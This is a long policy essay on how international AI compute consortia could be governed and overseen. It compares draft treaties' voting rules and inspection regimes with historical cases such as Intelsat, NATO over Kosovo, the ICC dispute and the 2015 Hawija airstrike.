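Scher and colleagues rely on the rivalry between the United States and China. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A technical body would collect declarations, monitoring data and inspection results from every country and pass all of them to Washington and Beijing.

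Each of the two strongest states would therefore have a well-informed critic, which most consortia with one dominant member lack. Other members would depend on these critics. The council could invite other countries to its discussions and show them relevant secrets, but it would choose which countries. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection, but both council members would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

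Smaller members would have one useful right. If Brazil, for example, suspected a violation in the United States, it could put a question of its choosing to the US government, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. Brazil could not ensure that the explanation was adequate.

The draft also protects whistleblowers, including officials, suppliers and researchers. It would void any contract that stopped them from reporting a violation and would oblige members to offer them asylum. Whistleblowers may be the best chance a country outside the council has of learning something that both Washington and Beijing would prefer to ignore. The public would get an official explanation only if a state took what the draft calls a protective action, such as seizing chips or bombing a data centre, and security concerns might delay even that explanation.

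### Counting the votes in Forethought's plan

Forethought presents its plan as a rough and probably mistaken first attempt, but it is specific enough to test. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to chip-making. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train advanced models for AI research outside the project.

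Each member's voting power would match its ownership share. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries "in good standing", and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as choosing the company, releasing a model, and amending or enforcing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. The plan's main text also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders for these decisions, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves this out.

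Suppose the Netherlands proposes letting a UN observer work at the largest data centre and read its training records. Admitting observers is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide. Even if every shareholder except the United States could vote and sided with the Dutch, they would have only 48 per cent of the vote, so the United States could reject the observer alone.

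The Dutch would weaken their position by arguing that the change is important enough to need a treaty amendment, since they would then need about 67 per cent and still have at most 48. Under either rule, the observer enters only if Washington agrees.

The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could also admit an observer against the wishes of all its partners. An American government that favoured openness could do so quickly, but its successor could remove the observer by the same vote. Writing the observer's access into the treaty before anyone signed would be safer, because removing that right would then take a two-thirds majority, which the United States would not have on its own.

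But its share of the votes could be larger than 52 per cent, because companies may own equity but not vote, and nobody can vote with unsold shares. The draft is also unclear on whether countries in good standing that have not joined the project would vote. It lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership.

| Which equity carries votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52 per cent |
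| All except the 23 points for later buyers, which are unsold or belong to companies | 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 52 of 67, or 77.6 per cent |

In the second and third cases, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes on its own, so under the appendix it could amend the treaty and remove the observer without any other votes. This could happen on the project's first day, before it had sold any shares to later members.

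The rule in the main text would prevent this. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need at least five others to agree. Founders that want outside observers should insist on keeping that rule in the treaty, and could add a fixed limit on any one country's share of the votes.

### Switches, split weights and shared profits

Forethought's proposal would also restrain the United States in other ways. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures, which are not in the draft treaty, are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project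 once it had built AGI.

A state can control a consortium's machines without being able to see what they are running. A Dutch prime minister with a shutdown switch could stop a dangerous training run but might not know that one was happening. A leader who has to guess will probably hesitate to switch off machines worth billions of dollars, and may pick the wrong moment. The switch would be much more useful with a daily record of large jobs, which outside observers could also read.

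A founder would learn equally little from its part of the weights, which is meaningless on its own if the encryption works. The founders could refuse to unlock a model, but to decide sensibly they would need test results and an explanation of what the United States wanted it for. The project would have to decrypt the weights in some form to run the model, unless it used methods that are still too slow for large systems. Once the founders had agreed to decryption, holding separate parts would not show them how anyone was using the model.

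Non-members would not get switches or weights. To be in good standing, a country must not have attacked members, for instance by hacking them, and must verifiably not have trained a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission. At the speed in the earlier 100,000-chip example, a training run that large would take more than nine months.

In return, a non-member country would get cheap but restricted use of some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a share of the profits. The members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

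Half of the 10 per cent reserved for these countries would be divided equally among them and the other half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 50 million people would own roughly 0.06 per cent. That stake might be valuable if AGI made the project very rich, but it falls far short of the 1 per cent of investment needed for a seat on the board. Nothing in the draft entitles these part-owners even to see the project's accounts.

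Kenya would have to show the project that it was not training large models, but the project would have no duty to show Kenya that it was keeping its promise about sovereignty. If an intelligence agency used one of the models to break into Kenyan government computers, Kenya would still receive its yearly payment. Removing a country's good standing and restoring it are both major decisions, and the United States could block the restoration. A country that relied on the models might therefore hesitate to make a public accusation.

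### How Intelsat reduced the American share

The plan borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States first dominated Intelsat and then gave up part of its power.

In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries. Telecommunications companies and the general public each owned half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that made Comsat the manager of Intelsat. Comsat also represented the United States on Intelsat's governing committee, so it had the largest vote in the body that supervised its work.

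The members divided the votes according to expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted calls of more than 2,000 kilometres within one country, which raised the American figure because of calls to places such as Hawaii. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points, which meant some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

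Intelsat's members had free access to all of its inventions and technical information, which the plan for AGI does not offer. They could also own the ground stations that used the satellites. A European telephone authority therefore did not have to rely on Comsat to find out whether a satellite worked.

These favourable terms were granted in exchange for a promise to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969 and lasted more than two years. The first conference produced too many competing proposals, so a committee narrowed them down. A compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis for the final text. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

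In the Dutch example, limiting the United States to 40 per cent of the vote would leave the other members with 60 per cent, enough to admit the UN observer by simple majority over American objections. If the decision needed two-thirds, the United States could still block it. Lowering the dominant member's share therefore helps outsiders only if the decision to admit them needs a simple majority.

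The United States accepted a smaller share partly because it had agreed in advance to reopen the terms. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Forethought argues that the United States depends even more on its allies for AI, since they supply much of the chip-making equipment and talent. Those allies could ask for outside observers as well as votes when the terms were renegotiated.

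The renegotiation could come too late. Forethought would replace its interim treaty within five years of the creation of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might for several years have had machines that can do nearly all human work, and might no longer need Dutch engineers or Japanese materials. The satellite negotiators did not face this risk, because a working satellite did not help the United States replace its partners. A founder that wants a real renegotiation should probably set a date that falls before the largest training runs, while its contribution is still hard to replace.

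Intelsat is also better evidence about oversight by partners than about oversight by outsiders. Observer nations attended the first conference in 1969, but they watched governments negotiate and did not see Comsat at work. The reforms gave smaller members more power but did little to help outsiders inspect the organisation.

### The risk of leaks

One objection to admitting outsiders is that any of them could leak the project's secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Stolen model weights could be just as damaging, and their owner could not get them back. Scher and colleagues concede that their own inspections might reveal sensitive information.

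Belfield replies that Fuchs was one of many Soviet spies, several of them American, so a purely national project would not have been safe either. Fuchs was also a scientist working on the bomb, with far more access than someone checking electricity use or a list of training runs would need.

How much observers add to the risk of a leak also depends on how many people already have access. Suppose a project has 1,000 staff, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking something serious in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. Adding ten equally trustworthy observers would raise it by less than half a percentage point. If foreign spies targeted the observers and made each ten times as likely to leak, the total would be about 67 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that each person's risk is independent, but they suggest that a project with a large staff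 would gain more from improving security for everyone than from excluding a few observers.

What the observers see matters as much as how many there are. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up around two terabytes, so nobody could memorise them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, and the host can log whatever they open.

Ideas are harder to contain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold. An engineer who understood a similar advance could explain it to a competitor in conversation.

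The objection is therefore strong against letting many people read training code, which the same draft requires inspectors to read. It is much weaker against showing them the dates and sizes of training runs or a redacted test result. A consortium could show that information to most observers and let only a few specialists read the code.

Belfield would also reassure Washington by putting the computers in the United States and leaving security to American agencies, under strict rules like those the country already uses to share secrets with its closest allies. This would probably reduce leaks, but it would also let the United States, as the dominant member, decide who was trustworthy enough to enter. American agencies could reject a critical inspector as a security risk without having to prove it.

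Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem with lists of inspectors whom governments have approved in advance. The host must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, which leaves little time to dispute an inspector's background. A government could still refuse to approve anyone, but the other members would know that before they needed an inspection.

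## Why dominant members resist outside visibility

A dominant member may resist outside visibility because an overseer might leak the consortium's secrets. It may also fear prosecution, interference in its operations or embarrassment at home, or want to know more than its partners do. Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. For example, an information barrier can hide a machine's design from an inspector, but it won't reassure a minister who is worried about the inspector's conclusions.

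### Protecting sources and technology

The usual argument for refusing access is that an inspector who sees enough of a site to check a claim will also learn unrelated things, some of which would help an enemy. On this argument, a state should refuse when that harm outweighs the benefit of being believed.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is strong evidence that such fears can be reasonable. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to explain why. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss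 whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The argument that inspections would expose secrets is weakest when a government uses it to refuse all access, because the risk depends on how close the secrets are to what is being inspected. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere". American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. They later asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty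 in 1987.

### How much inspection both sides can accept

Coe and Vaynman model this problem as a deal between two rival states. One promises not to build a weapon, and the other offers concessions in return and inspects to check that the promise is kept. Inspections have to be thorough enough to deter cheating. But if they reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking, or by arming itself to exploit the weaknesses it has found. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection deters cheating without revealing too much.

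A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. The inspected state gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 30, in forfeited concessions, if it is caught. Its expected gain from cheating is

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*,

which falls to zero when *p* is 25 per cent. The inspecting state gains 12 by keeping the deal. An attack would be worth 4 to it without inspections, and what its inspectors learn adds 20*p*. It keeps the deal as long as 4 + 20*p* is no more than 12, which means up to a *p* of 40 per cent. Both states can accept any level between 25 and 40 per cent.

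If the weapons sites are full of other secrets, so that inspections add 40*p* to the value of an attack, the maximum falls to 20 per cent. Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would then make an attack worthwhile, so no level suits both states.

Satellites could make this deal workable. If they catch 10 per cent of violations by themselves, the inspectors have to add only the other 15 percentage points. The value of an attack is then 4 + 40 × 0.15 = 10, less than the 12 that the inspecting state gains from the deal.

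| | Few secrets near the weapons | Many secrets near the weapons | Many secrets, with satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of detection | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Maximum chance of detection | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Acceptable levels | 25 to 40 per cent | None | 25 to 30 per cent |

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as they liked.

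The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit the model fairly well. The powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down. It had promised to protect France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise. A state may therefore want to hide a weakness from an ally as much as from an enemy.

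Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

The model concerns rivals, so applying it to a consortium is an inference. A parliament or a UN panel will not attack the dominant member, but what it learns could reach somebody who might, so the maximum depends on how well the outside body keeps secrets. The minimum may also be harder to reach, because an outside body often has no concessions to withdraw. If being caught carried no penalty in the example above, cheating would be worthwhile at every level of inspection short of certain detection.

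### Technology with two uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States have still managed to limit the military use of reactors, rockets and ships. They argue that the difficulty of doing so depends on how easily an inspector can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. Agreements are hardest to reach when both problems occur.

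Compute seems both hard to verify and risky to open to inspection. An inspector cannot tell military from civilian training by looking at the chips, and one data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an air force, each with its own secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this raises the minimum inspection needed to verify compliance and lowers the maximum that is safe to allow.

A consortium might be able to allow some inspection, rather than none, by keeping its joint work in a building with no other customers and by limiting the size of training runs rather than their purpose. These steps would not reveal what a finished model was for.

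### Avoiding prosecution

A government may also fear that an overseer's findings will be used to prosecute its soldiers, perhaps in a court whose authority it has never accepted. Even information collected to improve an operation can later become evidence, so the soldiers involved face less legal risk if no outsider has it.

The United States' dispute with the International Criminal Court (ICC) shows how far a dominant member may go to resist outside visibility. The court tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. The United States never joined, but Afghanistan did in 2003, and the court can prosecute crimes committed on a member's territory whatever the nationality of the accused. In 2014 a US Senate committee published a summary of its inquiry into the CIA's treatment of prisoners. The court's prosecutor drew on it three years later when she asked for permission to investigate,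 so the committee's domestic oversight had helped to build a foreign case against US personnel.

According to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026), the court's judges authorised an investigation in 2020 that covered American troops and intelligence officers as well as the Taliban and Afghan government forces. The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on court officials. In 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, gave the investigation of Americans a low priority, citing the difficulty of obtaining evidence.

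The dispute widened in November 2024, when the court's judges issued arrest warrants against two Israelis, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, until recently his defence minister, for alleged crimes in Gaza. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 President Trump called on every member to leave the court. On 9 October his administration, which had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, sanctioned the court itself. National Herald's *US escalates pressure on ICC with unprecedented sanctions targeting the court itself* gives both Afghanistan and the Israeli warrants as Washington's reasons. The US had earlier also sanctioned Palestinian rights groups that gave the court evidence, which may discourage other witnesses from coming forward.

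Americans and companies with American links now need a licence to deal with the International Criminal Court. One licence covers the transactions that keep the court running, but that licence expires in early April 2027, according to LHR Times' *US Sanctions on ICC Test a Court Pakistan Never Joined But Cites* (2026). The court has already had to find European replacements for American software, and it has ended its relationship with the insurer Axa.

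On 12 November the judges closed the part of the Afghan investigation that could have involved Americans. They cited "significant limitations" on the prosecutors' ability to investigate and secure evidence, but did not explain what these were. The prosecutors have appealed. The sanctions may have led to the ruling, but the prosecutors had complained about the evidence years before the court itself came under sanctions, so there may have been other causes.

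The dispute continued after the ruling. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had promised to keep dismantling the ICC until it no longer threatened Americans. Five days after the ruling, he called it a "fake court".

Even so, secrecy may not be a government's best protection. The court can take a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. A government that let a credible overseer examine the allegations, and then prosecuted anyone who had broken the law, would have a strong defence. And the United States objects to the court's authority over Americans, which is no reason to exclude an auditor who checks fuel bills, or an observer at a data centre whose reports are unlikely to interest a prosecutor.

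### Keeping freedom of action

Commanders worry that people allowed to watch an operation will soon want to run it. An ally that sees a target list can object to some of the targets, and an enemy may benefit from the delay while the allies argue.

NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo is the standard example of why dominant members resist outside visibility. All nineteen members had to agree before the campaign moved to a new phase. The leading allies also reviewed sensitive targets one by one, and France blocked attacks on some of the bridges in Belgrade. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who commanded the air operation, resented the allies' power to veto targets for American aircraft. He told the US Senate that October that he would have struck at the leadership in Belgrade from the first night.

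The United States kept part of the Kosovo campaign to itself by issuing separate orders for its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. The French defence ministry later complained that some American operations had taken place outside NATO's framework. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies invoked NATO's mutual defence clause for the first time, but Washington chose to run the war in Afghanistan itself, with partners it selected. Many observers thought memories of Kosovo were one reason.

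The Kosovo campaign is better evidence against giving allies a veto than against letting them see targeting decisions. France could stop a strike because the campaign needed its consent. An auditor who read the same target list a week later could not have stopped any of the strikes on it, although public criticism of one bridge attack might have made the next one harder to order.

Short also left out what the United States gained from consultation. The alliance held together until Yugoslavia gave in, and General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, thought allied support had been worth the trouble. Working alone did not prevent mistakes either. On 7 May an American stealth bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and had the right street address for it but put it in the wrong place on the map. Nobody can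 know whether an allied officer would have spotted the error, but the separate American orders gave the allies less chance to do so.

### Avoiding trouble at home

Leaders may keep outsiders away because they expect the findings to be accurate and unwelcome. Political opponents can quote an independent report, and voters may punish a failure they would not otherwise have heard about. A leader who says nothing can hope the problem will be solved before the public learns of it.

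Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records from the 1980s in which Soviet leaders concluded that their armed forces opposed missile inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders became willing to offer inspections, believing that these might embarrass the generals but would do little to weaken the country.

In a later example, Resolute Support, the American-led NATO mission in Afghanistan, regularly estimated how many of the country's districts the government controlled, and the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction published the results. The government's share fell from 72 per cent in late 2015 to 54 per cent in October 2018. The mission then stopped making the estimates, saying they were of limited use to the commander. This explanation may have been sincere, because the figures were rough. But the decision also removed a well-known sign that the war was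 going badly, at a time when the United States was negotiating with the Taliban.

Motives like this are hard to prove, since a government will nearly always have a more respectable explanation. The Pentagon may have delayed handing over the Iraq audits to avoid criticism or, as officials maintained, because it feared breaking the law.

An outside report does not always hurt a leader much at home. Grant and Keohane thought that the American public did not mind foreign criticism of the attack on Iraq, and a leader has little reason to suppress a report that voters will ignore. Concealment can also become the larger scandal if journalists later discover it.

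### Keeping partners dependent

A dominant member may also withhold information because it wants its partners to know less than it does. *Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, offers a theory of why partners accept this. The leading state can often manage without an international organisation, so weaker members have to give it a reason to take part. They let it bypass normal procedures when its vital interests are at stake, and in return they get a real share of the votes, which decide most ordinary business. The leading state intervenes informally, which works best if it learns of the organisation's plans before the other members do.

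Much of Stone's evidence comes from the IMF. The United States has roughly a sixth of the votes there, but it also has easy access to the staff, who work a short distance from the US Treasury and consult it long before a loan reaches the board. Stone found that the staff usually set loan conditions with considerable independence, but that a country important to the United States could get easier conditions when it was in trouble. American access can be very direct. In late 1997, for example, a senior Treasury official flew to Seoul while the IMF was negotiating its rescue of South Korea.

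The United States has used military intelligence as leverage too. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing the Ukrainian government to negotiate with Russia. It resumed sharing on the day Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. Ukraine was in a poor position to resist because it had no full substitute for American satellites.

Stone's theory better explains why a leading state would withhold information from its partners than why it would refuse an outside overseer. An auditor sworn to secrecy could read American files without informing Germany or Japan. The IMF has published far more of its documents since the late 1990s, with American support, yet the United States remains its most influential member. This suggests that the advantage lies mainly in learning things early. If so, a dominant member would lose little leverage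 from a report published after the decision.

### What a leading state gains by being seen

The political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state has good reasons to be open. A country that emerges from a war much stronger than the rest frightens weaker states, which may resist it or seek protection elsewhere. Coercing them takes a lot of resources. The leading state can instead join institutions where weaker states can see its intentions and argue with it. This gives them less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and makes them more likely to cooperate willingly. The leading state gives up some freedom while it is strong in the hope of keeping a favourable order after its lead has shrunk.

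Ikenberry compares the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and the last is his strongest case. The United States tied itself to NATO and to new economic institutions, including the IMF, although it was powerful enough to demand a great deal without them. Its political system also let allied governments follow debates in Congress, lobby officials and read the American press, so they did not have to guess what Washington was planning. The alliance survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, its main enemy, and Ikenberry counts this as further evidence.

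Critics such as Randall Schweller reply that fear of the Soviet Union held the Western allies together, and that American institutions did little to restrain the United States. The Nuclear Planning Group partly supports both sides, since it reassured the allies but left the final decision on American weapons with Washington.

Ikenberry's evidence also concerns partners more than outsiders. A Belgian diplomat could learn a good deal in Washington, but this did not give the UN or a neutral country any right to examine NATO's operations. Ikenberry's reasoning could extend to outsiders whose fear harms the dominant member. For instance, non-members that distrusted a compute consortium might build a rival, and letting their observers in could make this less likely.

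### Telling a body that can keep a secret

Members can reassure others without publishing sensitive information. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study governments and companies that have information an international organisation could use but fear exposing a spy, a satellite's abilities or a commercial secret. Carnegie and Carson find that these governments and companies disclose more when the organisation has a reliable system for keeping information confidential. They tested this using statistics, interviews and archives on nuclear proliferation, trade, war crimes and foreign investment.

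The nuclear case is the closest to military oversight. The IAEA long relied mainly on what governments declared to it. After inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the agency became more willing to use intelligence from its members. In February 1993 its Board looked at American satellite photographs of sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. Because the session was closed, the United States could support its accusation without publishing the pictures.

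Confidentiality can also damage the work it is meant to help. In the ICC's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the prosecutor had promised secrecy to obtain more than 200 documents, many of them from the UN. Some might have helped the defence, but the prosecutor was not free to disclose them, so the judges halted the trial for five months in 2008 until they could resolve the problem.

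Much of Carnegie and Carson's evidence is about governments that inform on others. The United States wanted the IAEA to know about North Korea's waste sites, but a dominant member asked to report its own misconduct has no such motive. The trade and investment cases are closer to the dominant member's situation because governments and companies disclose their own commercial secrets, but they usually do so to win a dispute.

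The outside body must also be as secure as it appears. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state had complied. But they add that a state may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that an enemy will infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq.

### When dominant members give way

Dominant members have accepted outside visibility mainly when they needed something others could refuse to provide. In Iraq, the United States agreed to wider powers for the audit board shortly before it asked other governments for money. It admitted European overseers to the Treasury because it wanted payment records that were stored in Europe.

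Countries that host bases have had similar leverage. From 1997 to 2003, American and British aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from Incirlik in Turkey. A Turkish general shared command, and the Turkish parliament had to renew its permission every six months, so Turkey could observe the operation closely and had regular chances to end it.

A rival's accusations can have the same effect. The UN Command in Korea still gives Swiss and Swedish officers access to its exercises, which helps it answer the charge that it is preparing an invasion. The AUKUS governments have a strong reason to keep the IAEA informed about their submarines, because China raises the subject at the IAEA's Board. In both cases the outsiders are useful to the people they watch, which probably protects their access better than a sense of duty would.

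But dominant members can resist openness even when they need others' help. In 2025 the United States wanted the Security Council to approve the Gaza force and other countries to supply its troops, yet the Council obtained only a report every six months. Its members feared that the ceasefire would collapse if they held out for more. Partners seem to do best when they can safely wait and make access a condition before they hand over money, data or bases. In a compute consortium, a country that supplies chip-making equipment or electricity would have to ask for access before the data centre was finished.

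A change of leader may also help. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises her 2026 book, which argues that political uncertainty, including a leadership transition, can make arms control between enemies possible. The Soviet Union changed its mind about missile inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Outside bodies might therefore prepare detailed proposals while a government is still refusing them, so that they are ready if its successor is willing to accept them.

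### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a recent but imperfect test of these ideas. It came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration remained open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

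The United States and China did not sign Macron's Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the discussions. This pattern of signing is roughly what the theories predict. American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI compute, so their governments have the most to hide and the least need for other countries' information. Most of the governments that signed have little advanced AI of their own and would learn more than they revealed.

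However, the commitments are so weak that we can infer little from them about what either government would accept. Signers agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, which lets each signer decide what is sensitive. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

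Even the wording of the priorities varies. The version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results on verification, but the Canadian text omits the word. Neither provides for inspectors. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that such statements will not work without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

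A missing signature does not show a government's motive. Most of the world's governments had not signed by 10 November, and few of them have frontier models to protect. Positions also change from one declaration to the next. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that China signed a statement on open and ethical AI at an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. By November 2026, Britain had signed the later declaration and China had not.

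OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though they have some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. They may have done so because they had already admitted outside evaluators and the text requires little more, or because they wanted customers and regulators to trust them. Either explanation suggests that the need to protect technology does not always lead its owner to refuse outside testing.

The United States was willing to sign a different agreement days later. The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains* describes the San Francisco Declaration, under which members of Pax Silica will identify important AI technologies and protect them together. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both declarations. Washington apparently had no objection to joint commitments on AI, at least when they were meant to keep technology from rivals. The Paris signers' first published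 evaluations will be a better test of openness than their signatures, because they will show how much each company and government has left out as sensitive.

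## What withheld information does to oversight

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s from the American-led coalition, Operation Inherent Resolve, bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq then held by Islamic State. Explosives stored in the factory also blew up, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. Al-Bayati (2025), in *Position Paper for the Roundtable on the Humanitarian Situation in Hawija*, counts at least 85 verified deaths and more than 500 injured. The Dutch public did not learn that its air force was responsible until October 2019, and an official inquiry was still receiving footage of the attack in December 2025.

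### How the coalition chose the target

The coalition took each target through six stages, from finding it to assessing the damage. According to CENTCOM's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the summary of an American investigation, a working group considered the factory on 28 May and a coordination board validated it the next day. The coalition's commander then approved it for an early strike, and on 31 May his deputy for air operations cleared the strike for 2 June. According to *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, from the same investigation, the CIA agreed with the choice of target but noted possible damage in the residential neighbourhood next door.

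The Netherlands joined at the fifth stage, when the coalition needed aircraft. A Dutch officer at the air operations centre in Qatar, known as the red card holder, could refuse any strike that broke the laws of war or Dutch rules. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The coalition's computer estimate for Hawija was zero civilian deaths.

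The red card holder had little means of checking such an estimate. The Five Eyes countries shared the underlying intelligence only with one another, and other members had to trust it. The Dutch inquiry into the strike, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), usually called the Sorgdrager Commission after its chair, found an email about a different strike, in October 2014. In it, a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote that he had to trust the damage estimate because he was not allowed to see the calculation.

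The Netherlands had also sent too few people. The red card holder had no intelligence analyst or lawyer beside him, although the United States had told its partners what staff it expected. Dutch military intelligence warned the head of the armed forces about this in the autumn of 2014. It wanted dozens of extra posts, costing several million euros, but the cabinet had already given parliament a troop limit. The agency's staff did not start work at the Qatar centre until May 2016.

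Better access to information might not have saved Hawija. The Commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services had failed to notice how much explosive the factory held, so the Americans could not have shared that information. However, both countries' forces should have known that people, including displaced families, lived in the industrial zone. The pilots' target summary mentioned home-made explosives but not the nearby neighbourhoods. An analyst in Qatar might have asked how much explosive a car-bomb factory was likely to contain, and a lawyer might have doubted an estimate of zero deaths that did not account for that explosive.

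### The box ticked "no"

The pilots on the attack film call the explosion "huge" and "not normal". CENTCOM's investigators counted 136 buildings destroyed, 127 severely damaged and 417 moderately or lightly damaged.

The next morning another Dutch F-16 filmed the site. The commander of the Dutch detachment already suspected civilian deaths and had told colleagues in The Hague. But he ticked "no" for suspected civilian casualties in his after-action report, which Dutch prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), he did so because he had seen no "hard evidence". Prosecutors did not hear about the suspicion for eight months.

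Two official inquiries disagree about that tick. The Sorgdrager Commission concluded that the commander should have reported his suspicion. A panel of three outsiders decided that he had completed the form carefully, fully and truthfully in the circumstances (Rijksoverheid, *Uitkomsten bekend naar extra onderzoeken Nederlandse wapeninzet Hawija in 2015*, 2026). The panel judged him partly by the practice of the time. If officers then usually waited for proof before reporting a suspicion, he may have acted as his colleagues would have, and the form could not serve the purpose prosecutors needed it for.

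The Americans reached a judgement sooner, making a preliminary finding on 5 June that reports of civilian deaths were credible and confirming it a week later. They had been considering publicising the strike, and had asked the Dutch for footage that did not reveal which country had carried it out, but they dropped the idea on 5 June.

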